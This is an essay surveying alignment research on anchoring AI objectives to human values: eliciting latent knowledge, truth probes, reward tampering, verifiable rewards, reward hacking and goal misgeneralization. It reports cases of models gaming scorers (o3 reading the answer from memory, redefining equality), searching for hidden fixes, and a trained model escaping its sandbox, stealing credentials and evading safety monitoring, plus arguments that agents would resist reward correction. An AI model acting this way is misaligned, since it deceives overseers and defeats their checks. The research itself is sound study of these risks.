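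Demski would rather not settle for the best available translation, because even the best one may be bad. He suggests that people should judge whether an AI tracks the things they care about better than they do themselves. Someone with only a rough idea of depression can reasonably trust a psychiatrist who has transformed its treatment, even though the psychiatrist has a different concept of it. On this view, people need reason to think the AI's estimates are accurate. If the goal were agreement with people's own estimates, the AI could achieve it by misleading them. The suggestion seems right as a standard, but an AI could also win people's trust by only appearing to be as competent as the psychiatrist.

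Demski sees the pointers problem as a cluster of problems, and mismatched variables are only one of them. People can't evaluate a whole world, so someone has to define what it would mean for the same people to evaluate it more completely. An agent also has to start serving human values before it has learned them, using feedback that fits many different sets of values. Even an agent that overcame all these difficulties might find it easier to change what people value than to provide it.

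### Goals stated in an outdated model

The same mismatch can arise inside a single agent when it improves its own model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its programmers gave it the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. Its goal refers to things that its new model may not contain, and it can't make plans until it has reinterpreted the goal.

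Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the room itself, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U be the value the agent gave to each state in its old model. For each state s in the new model, a function φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state o. The new value of s is then

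U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · U(o).

To find φ, a computer searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible. Suppose the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. The result should nearly match the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also agree on what the agent would see.

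De Blanc tested this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle place to the old second and third with a probability of about one half each. The new right end therefore has a value of 1 and every other place 0, so the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect.

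The translation would have worked less well if the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. It gives the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5, though the original goal gives no reason to consider the middle half as good. The ends are easier to match because the agent can see when it has reached one. The places between them all look alike, and values that concern what nobody observes are harder to match for the same reason.

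De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also doesn't account for why the programmers chose the goal. If they wanted the agent at the right end because a patient was lying there, the agent should go to the patient, even if the new model puts the patient at the fourth position.

### The reporter in the vault

An AI may be able to learn the translation between its model and a person's by answering questions, even if nobody can write that translation down. Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about things people can't see. Their example is the vault with the diamond and the camera.

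The vault's AI has a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure considers many series of actions and picks one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect replica, and people would still rate its predicted footage highly.

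Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must somehow represent the replacement to predict the footage correctly, since the replica is why the camera will still show a diamond. They therefore add a reporter, another network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owners could then reject any plan for which the answer was no.

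Training might produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the room. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted footage would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person who labels the footage |
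|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect replica | No | Yes | Yes |

The trainers need correct answers, so they use situations like the first two, in which people can tell what happened. Both reporters then answer every training question correctly, so training favors neither. Adding harder cases can make training favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 clips because of replicas, the direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000.

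Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more general versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible score simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that does not favor one agent over another when their scores are equal may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

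The second theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't rule out avoiding the problem by choosing between agents based on how they arrive at their answers. But Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even without ghosts or unfamiliar physics.

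### Two attempts to favor the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues tested proposals by trying to imagine a case in which each would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels the footage. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer now loses points.

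But training could produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would answer as well as the direct translator whenever the deception used ideas that people have, but it would miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person understands.

The trainers could try to close this gap by having AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this teaching would always keep up with the predictor, because training a network to predict well may take far less computation than producing knowledge that people can understand. They also consider having people adopt whichever model predicts best. But that model might contain no variable for "diamond", so people using it would no longer know how to label the footage.

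A different approach penalizes reporters for the computation they use. A direct translator should need less computation than a human simulator, because it can reuse the predictor's work and look up the answer, while the simulator has to work through everything a person would infer from the footage.

This penalty fails if the predictor is large enough. Suppose simulating a person takes a million steps. With a modest predictor, translation might take a thousand steps, so the penalty would favor the honest reporter. But if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, finding the diamond might take ten million steps, while simulating the person would still take a million. The penalty would then favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought this objection left more hope than their earlier ones, because a well-chosen set of difficult training cases might force the simulator to keep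 using a lot of computation.

They deliberately use a strict standard, rejecting a proposal if they can conceive of one way it could fail. A computation penalty might still work on the networks developers actually build, especially if those networks form roughly human concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a solution for the worst case exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

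### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has solved the worst case, but researchers have learned more about what current language models represent. They often use a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. A probe that reliably detected truth would do part of what the direct translator is meant to do.

Such a probe could, however, detect what a user expects to hear rather than what is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a test of this on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, which made the true statements the surprising ones. Probes trained on any one of five ordinary kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on these statements and on sycophantic lies. This resembles the vault problem because truth and expectation had matched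 in the probes' training cases.

A probe can also confuse the truth with whatever the model is about to answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the two are the same. When the model was deceiving someone, these probes detected the true answer in the network's middle layers and the opposite answer in later ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that the model still represented the truth while giving a false answer. The paper recommends adding labeled examples of deception to the probe's training data, which requires someone who knows the truth. The probes also did not consistently identify actual lies among the model's own responses.

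Researchers can test such methods properly only if they know what a model is hiding. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides models trained to use a fact, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it. A second model, acting as an auditor, tries to discover the secret. Researchers can use this setup to compare methods fairly, but all of these secrets are easy to state in human language. Success would show that a method can uncover a fact people already understand, which is easier than translating one they don't.

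Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make a model generalize to a better evaluator than it had in training. They gave a small language model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, with s varying between 0.5 and 1.5. Each prompt also said how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers described to the model a kind of evaluator it had never encountered, one who couldn't be swayed at all.

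The model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 percent after the same training without the descriptions. Training worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. The task was also easier than the vault case. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer, so training already included evaluators who rewarded the truth, and the model had to extend a pattern it had seen. The vault's owners have no evaluator who can recognize a perfect replica, though they might be able to order other evaluators from less to more perceptive and hope that the pattern continues.

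Another proposal is to design the system from the start to distinguish what is true from what people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes an AI that learns from statements of the form "author A wrote X" instead of from X itself. For each statement, the system must include "X is true" among the latent variables that could explain why A wrote it. It then estimates the probability of each variable given all the data. This is meant to make training favor explanations based on facts over imitation of what people say.

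This design favors some equally accurate systems over others, so it tries to use the exception that the impossibility theorem allows. It is uncertain whether the variable labeled "X is true" would track the truth. The variable could instead represent "well-informed people believe X", which also explains a great deal of what people write but differs from the truth in exactly the cases that matter here. Much depends on whether the system has enough data that only the facts can explain, such as instrument readings.

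ARC's work has moved toward predicting rare failures from a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a detector that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that an alarm has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by running the model and counting alarms would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but someone who knew about the three conditions could measure each separately, with about three million trials in total.

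Better estimates of this kind would help developers train a model to avoid outputs that the detector recognizes. But a sufficiently capable model might fool the detector, just as it might fool the owners watching the camera. ARC mostly leaves this problem for later work. One of its older ideas was to notice when an output looks good for an unusual reason, such as when the diamond in the footage is a replica. An ARC researcher writes that work on this idea is mostly on hold, and that nobody has yet turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

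### Value as an ideal response

Some philosophers would question the assumption that value is out in the world, where people may fail to recognize it. In 1989, David Lewis defended a dispositional theory, on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes the craving would go away desires smoking without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means picturing as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like to have it.

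If Lewis is right that value is response-dependent, an agent doesn't need to find a further fact about value in its own model. This would help when a human variable has no counterpart in that model. The agent could describe the linked problems that make up depression and ask which of them people would want to be without once they fully appreciated what each was like. People who stopped believing in ghosts could likewise learn what to value by getting to know ways of living that don't depend on ghosts. The theory also gives the right result for the hidden genocide, since people who fully imagined it would not value the world that contained it.

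Lewis's theory is less help with the vault, because it explains what makes something a value but not whether we have obtained it. Under ideal conditions, the woman with the missing brother would value his being alive and happy, but whether he is alive does not depend on how she or anyone else would respond. In the earlier formula, the theory helps to settle u, but the agent still has to find out Z and report it.

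Lewis's ideal conditions make this problem more pressing, because people can only become acquainted with a situation that somebody describes to them. If a human simulator provides the description, the owners will vividly and completely imagine a room with a diamond in it, and approve of a plan that loses the diamond. If the agent's model includes facts that no person could understand, it is unclear what full acquaintance with them would involve. Lewis also allowed that people might value different things under ideal conditions, in which case the agent would need to know whose responses count.

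The ARC researcher favors a modest version of the same idea, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. This doesn't require a complete theory of value today, but the AI must still make the world better by the user's eventual judgment without simply influencing that judgment, which the researcher calls "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside". Christiano and colleagues suggested a similar plan in 2021, in which people assisted by AI could score possible futures by asking mostly mundane questions, such as whether everyone is safe and still free to choose what happens next. Those questions are about latent variables too, so the plan works only if the AI answers honestly.

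## Objectives scored by the world and not by people

A developer can score many tasks without asking anyone whether the result is good. A program can count the points in a game, read a thermometer or run a set of software tests, and it can do this millions of times for very little money. One influential theory of general intelligence also doesn't require people. It describes an agent that receives a number from its surroundings and tries to make that number large.

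### A definition of intelligence that mentions no people

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and took their common core to be an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To define this mathematically, they needed a way to give an agent its goal. A built-in goal would limit each agent to one task, and a goal explained in words would rule out agents without language. They chose a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that the environment sends to the agent at each step along with its other observations. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but anything can earn it. For example, a dog always wants treats and can learn to fetch or roll over to get them.

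In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads only a quarter of the time, so a good player always guesses one. If the coins are bent, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

An agent's intelligence is its performance over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

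Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Suppose the coin game pays 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing one head then earns 0.5 on average, and always guessing two heads earns 0.25. If the shortest program for the game is 20 bits long, the better strategy adds 0.5/2²⁰, or about half a millionth, to the agent's score. A game that takes one more bit to describe counts half as much. (Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can work out K for every environment.)

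This formula gives no special weight to environments that contain people. The sum includes an environment in which a person presses a button whenever the agent is kind, and another in which the reward is the number of paperclips. The paperclip environment might even get more weight, because a reward that counts paperclips probably takes fewer bits to specify than one that depends on a person's approval.

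*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to weight those environments. Without it, somebody would have to choose the weights, and could favor environments that contain people. That would change which agents count as intelligent, but each of them would still be maximizing a number.

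### The reward and what it stands for

An agent that maximizes a number has an incentive to manipulate whatever supplies that number, much as a dog that wants treats may learn to open the cupboard where they are kept as well as to roll over.

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards by trial and error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that in practice the reward is a value in a computer's memory, which a general agent might be able to change. The standard theory misses this possibility because it assumes that whatever provides the reward lies outside the agent's environment, so the agent can get more reward only by doing things that the provider responds to.

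*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an idealized agent that learns about its goal from observations can never tell a message apart from what the message refers to. Suppose the city scores its air-quality agent with rooftop monitors. The agent might hypothesize that its reward depends on the particles in the air, or that it depends on the number the agent receives. Its observations so far fit both hypotheses. The agent could test them by taping filters over the monitors. If its reward went up while the air stayed dirty, the first hypothesis would be wrong. But no result could refute the second, because every reward the agent observes is a number it received.

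Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 a day, and the agent gives the second hypothesis a 10 percent chance. It expects filtered monitors to yield 1 a day if that hypothesis is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Over a single day, tampering is worse than honest work, with an expected reward of 0.28. But an agent with 1,000 days ahead of it can tamper once and then keep whichever method works better. It risks losing 0.6 on the first day for a chance to gain 0.2 every day, or 200 in total. The expected gain is 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 0.6, or about 19.5.

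An agent that cared only about today's reward would leave the monitors alone. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, called myopia, as one of five remedies, and they have concerns about all five. The other four are imitating people, avoiding risk, choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one, and inferring what people want from their behavior.

The argument depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent gave the second hypothesis a chance of only 1 in 1,000, the same test would lose about 0.4 on average, though over 10,000 days it would again yield an average gain. The argument also assumes that the agent pursues reward, and training may or may not produce such an agent.

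Using human ratings would not remove the agent's incentive to take control of the source of its score. If the score came from residents' phone calls, the agent would have the same reason to take over the phone line. So even a score that starts as a human judgment does not anchor an agent's objective to human perception and values if the agent pursues the score itself.

### Proofs that a machine can check

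A verifiable reward is a score that comes from a mechanical check, without a human rating. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, because languages such as Lean let a computer check every step. Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Training works like this:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, where "m is even" means that m = r + r for some whole number r.
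2. The agent writes a proof. If m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b), so m + n is even.
3. The checker tests whether each step follows by the rules of logic and whether the proof ends with the right statement. It then accepts or rejects the proof.
4. An accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The training algorithm makes the agent more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones.

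A proof's score depends only on its validity, which, unlike its elegance, doesn't depend on how mathematicians respond to it. A valid proof of 9,000 lines, most of them unnecessary, scores 1, and an elegant argument with a single gap scores 0. An agent also can't get a bad proof accepted by making it sound convincing, which is how Wen and colleagues' models persuaded human judges.

Objectives that don't depend on human scoring allow training on a scale that raters could never match. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. A person who spent one minute on each new proof would need 190 years without a break. AlphaProof became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

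Developers train coding agents in much the same way, as *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains. The agent gets a description of a bug and a copy of the project from before the fix. It earns its reward if its version passes hidden tests that the old code fails and the repaired code passes.

An agent learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, those two score above average, so training encourages them and discourages the other six. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the scores are the same and there is no difference to learn from. Developers therefore look for tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

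### Where people still come in

Somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving and make sure that each formal statement means what was intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. An agent can prove that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, and the checker will accept the proof. A mathematician who read the statement quickly might assume ordinary subtraction and expect the answer to be −1.

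Software tests have the same weakness. The tests for a payroll program cover the cases their author thought of. If the author forgot about employees who leave mid-month, a program can pass every test and still pay those employees the wrong amount.

An agent scored on the money a bakery makes from sales is partly anchored to customers' tastes, because sales depend on what customers like. But the score measures only what they buy, so the agent could also increase it with misleading labels.

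### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the measured results of their actions. Chatbots usually learn from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgment, in which a person judges a proposed answer before anyone has tried it. They argue that this limits what an agent can discover, because raters will reject good ideas that they don't appreciate. An agent trained to agree with the experts of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and could have moved beyond them only by testing ideas against the world. AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself.

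Their alternative is a "grounded" reward, which measures the results of the agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor's on exam results, and a materials science agent's on the strength of a new alloy. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

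The proposal keeps some human responses in the score, but collects them after the outcome instead of before it. This is a clear improvement for properties that depend on people's responses, such as tastiness. It helps less with effects that people can't detect. The residents breathing carbon monoxide, for example, would still report clean air.

An agent with a single fixed reward would be useful for only one purpose, so Silver and Sutton suggest that users should be able to adjust it. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and put out a reward. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

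r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a measurement and each w is a weight that the network can change in response to the user's feedback. Someone who asks to get fitter might start with a weight of 0.7 on steps and 0.3 on sleep. A day that scores 1.0 for steps and 0.2 for sleep then earns 0.76. If the user complains of exhaustion, the network might change the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the same day would earn 0.52. A small amount of feedback can direct a great deal of learning in this way.

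Silver and Sutton think this could also make agents safer. If an agent's reward came from making paperclips, people could change the reward at the first signs of concern, before paperclips used up the Earth's resources. But they say nothing guarantees perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand.

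### Whether users could correct the reward in time

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on this type of agent, agrees that reinforcement learning will probably drive the most powerful future systems. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the plan would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

He starts with the proposal's own examples. An agent rewarded for the steps a fitness tracker records could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or threaten to kill its user unless they exercised. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could steal money around the world in case it became useful, or bribe whoever runs the exam. Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard would apply to rewarding the user's signs of happiness, since the agent could produce those signs by force.

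Byrnes thinks adjustable weights only let the user choose among bad rewards. He imagines a system that combines 100 measurements and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He also doubts that an agent would keep accepting corrections. Today developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working and stay profitable until agents can plan well enough to treat corrections as another obstacle.

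An agent's response to a correction depends on what it maximizes. If it evaluates plans with its current weights, it has a reason to resist new ones, much as an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to adopt another goal. An agent that maximizes the score it later receives has no reason to resist new weights, but it has a reason to steer the user toward ones that are easy to score well on, and neither agent has a reason to help the user choose weights wisely.

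Byrnes's examples apply only to an agent that searches hard for the highest score and has the power to cheat or coerce people. The proposal might work well for a fitness app that can only send messages, because the app has no access to a paint shaker and its user can delete it. But Silver and Sutton recommend the proposal for superhuman agents that pursue goals over many years, and they give no argument that people could still change such an agent's reward against its interests.

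Rewarding an agent only for results within the next hour would reduce the danger, as myopia did with the monitors. Byrnes points out that this would also give up long-term planning, one of the proposal's main attractions. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one.

### Goals that are profitable and easy to state

Companies may not wait for a safe reward function if an unsafe one makes money. Grace includes this argument in her outline of the case for AI risk, much of which she then disputes. Her example is an advanced AI whose only goal is to maximize company revenue. No one needs a theory of human values to specify this goal, because accounting software already calculates revenue. The company might do well for a time, until the AI had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harmed society.

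Grace doubts that the market will demand such relentless maximizers. If they are hard to use without causing damage, buyers will probably prefer something milder, just as employers often prefer staff who reliably follow rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. An AI could try to make Walmart profitable as a person would, by making plans and forecasting sales, and never consider building technology to manipulate everyone's brains.

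This is plausible when the buyer suffers the damage. A shop will soon replace an agent that insults its customers. But some of the harm will fall on other people, and Grace expects buyers to choose somewhat more goal-directed systems than would be best for society as a whole. For example, a factory's agent could save the company money by polluting a river, which would harm the people downstream.

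### Cheating on tests

Coding agents already show how mechanical scores can go wrong. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way the system's designers did not want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the testing organization METR, describes several cases involving OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 was told to write a fast program to perform a calculation. It wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory, returned it, and stopped the scorer from measuring the real running time. In another, o3 changed the meaning of "equal" so that the scorer would treat any output as a match for the right answer.

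METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in a second collection, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. On one task in the second collection, it occurred in every run.

o3 often seemed to know what the user wanted. After it had planned the first of these hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with real-world research, although METR notes that the scenario was obviously contrived. People had a financial incentive to score well on METR's tasks, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the same way.

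Byrnes regarded o3's dishonesty as a minor training problem that companies would soon fix without new ideas. METR was less confident. Cheating is bad for customers, so developers already had a commercial reason to prevent it, but several companies' models still cheated.

Tests in 2026 partly support both views. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited loopholes in its tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 percent of the time. The two Claude models completed 86.2 and 88.5 percent of the tasks, so a model can do well without cheating. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with mechanical checks, without first giving it example answers to imitate. One model is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect if mechanical rewards encourage cheating and other training restrains it.

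The results were worse on harder tasks. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult problems from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times per problem. Gui had removed later versions of the code and blocked internet access, so the official fixes were not available. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's history, then its internal storage, and then the rest of the computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, as its only suspicious-looking search was a reasonable part of the task. No model searched for the answer on two of the easier problems.

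Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. Some of the searches may be less serious than they sound, since a human engineer might also look for an existing fix. But the habit would be useless on a bug nobody has fixed yet, which is the kind employers usually need help with.

A program can also pass its tests without any cheating and still not work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used two sets of tests for each task. The agents could see the first set, which checked features one at a time. The second set was hidden and combined the same features, as a real user would. For a calendar program, the visible tests might check repeating events and time zones separately, while a hidden test might check that a weekly meeting shows the right time after the user flies to Tokyo.

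Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking. Some of it may instead reflect limited ability, because features are harder to combine than to build separately. That would also help explain why smaller models did worse. In either case, the user gets a faulty program that scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests.

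### From cheating on tests to attacking computers

Cheating in training can also affect what a model does elsewhere. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a model about the size of the company's Opus models on 80 of the company's real training environments with known loopholes. They wanted to see what might happen in an ordinary training run if a developer did not work hard to prevent reward hacking.

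The model learned to exploit the loopholes. In simulations afterward, it broke out of its restricted computer system, stole login credentials and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key. In one simulation it did this even after describing the target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack, which is good evidence that the training was responsible.

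Cohen and colleagues had derived reward tampering for an idealized agent, and here a language model was willing to do it in a test. But the model's aims seem to have been narrower than the idealized agent's. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task it was working on. When there was no obvious grader, or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, it appeared aligned, which makes such a model hard to detect. The researchers report that ordinary behavioral tests gave little sign of the problem. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for behavior that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards, whether or not the model wants reward for its own sake.

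### Closing the loopholes

A developer could have a second model watch for cheating and penalize it. METR warns that the agent may then learn to cheat in ways the second model misses, as with an imperfect detector of flattery. METR thinks it would be safer, though harder, to use the second model to find loopholes and then fix the scoring program. For the fast calculation, a developer could keep the correct answer on a separate computer that the agent's code cannot reach.

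Qi and colleagues recommend looking for loopholes before training and monitoring the model during it. Since some cheating will probably get through, they also suggest inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may use the loopholes. This permission is meant to keep a model that cheats from learning a general habit of breaking rules. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to prevent as models become more capable.

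Repairing a scoring program also requires someone to recognize that a high score came from cheating. METR's reviewers sometimes needed close knowledge of a task to tell a clever shortcut from a fragile trick. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer list that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but wasn't certain it was cheating.

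## Whether an agent adopts the objective it was scored on

Even if a developer closed every loophole, so that an agent could score well only by doing what people wanted, the agent's objective might still not be anchored to human judgment. Training changes an agent according to how it behaves, and agents with very different goals can behave identically throughout training. This is how the hypothetical air-quality agent ended up with the goal of empty roads. The problem differs from reward hacking because an agent with the wrong goal may score badly as soon as conditions change, whereas an agent that hacks its reward gets a high score.

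### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it 10 points. Nothing else earns points, so the score captures exactly what the designers want.

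In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated 100,000 different levels so that the agent couldn't memorize a route, and training lasted 200 million time steps. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In what Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that forgot how to jump would also score badly, but it would be too incompetent to do as much damage.

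Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. Let π be how the agent acts, and let π_R and π_R′ be the best ways of earning each reward. Then:

- On the training levels, π ≈ π_R ≈ π_R′.
- On the new levels, π ≈ π_R′, but π_R is different.

The training levels can't show which reward the agent is pursuing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 new levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it 55.50 percent of the time. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

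The original agent's goal was better described as going right than as reaching the right-hand wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. The critic, a network trained alongside the agent to estimate how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. So a single training run with a flawless score taught the agent to go right and the critic to value the wall, and taught neither to value the coin.

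In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, because training hadn't shown whether shape or color mattered, and a person would have had to guess too.

An agent can also learn to treat a means as an end. In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

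### Moving the coin during training

A little variety in training helps an agent adopt the objective it was scored on. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

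But this remedy requires the developer to notice that two goals coincide and to know how to separate them. It is easy to tell a coin from the right-hand end of a level, but much harder to separate "what people approve of" from "what is good for them", because the developer needs cases where people approve of something bad and somebody knows that it is bad. A little variety is also sometimes not enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it kept using the top right corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

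Armstrong and colleagues tried to get the agent to detect the ambiguity on its own. Their method compares unscored pictures from the new levels with what earned a reward in training. It produced two possible goals that both fit the training data, and a person could choose between them by looking at one picture of each.

| Agent | Coin reached on new levels |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
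| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| New method, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| New method, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

This is promising, because a single answer from a person improved the agent's behavior on levels where it received no reward. But the method is proprietary, and the test covered one game with two candidate goals, one of which happened to be right. A general agent might have thousands of candidate goals, some of which a person could not tell apart with any picture.

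### What a reward does to an agent

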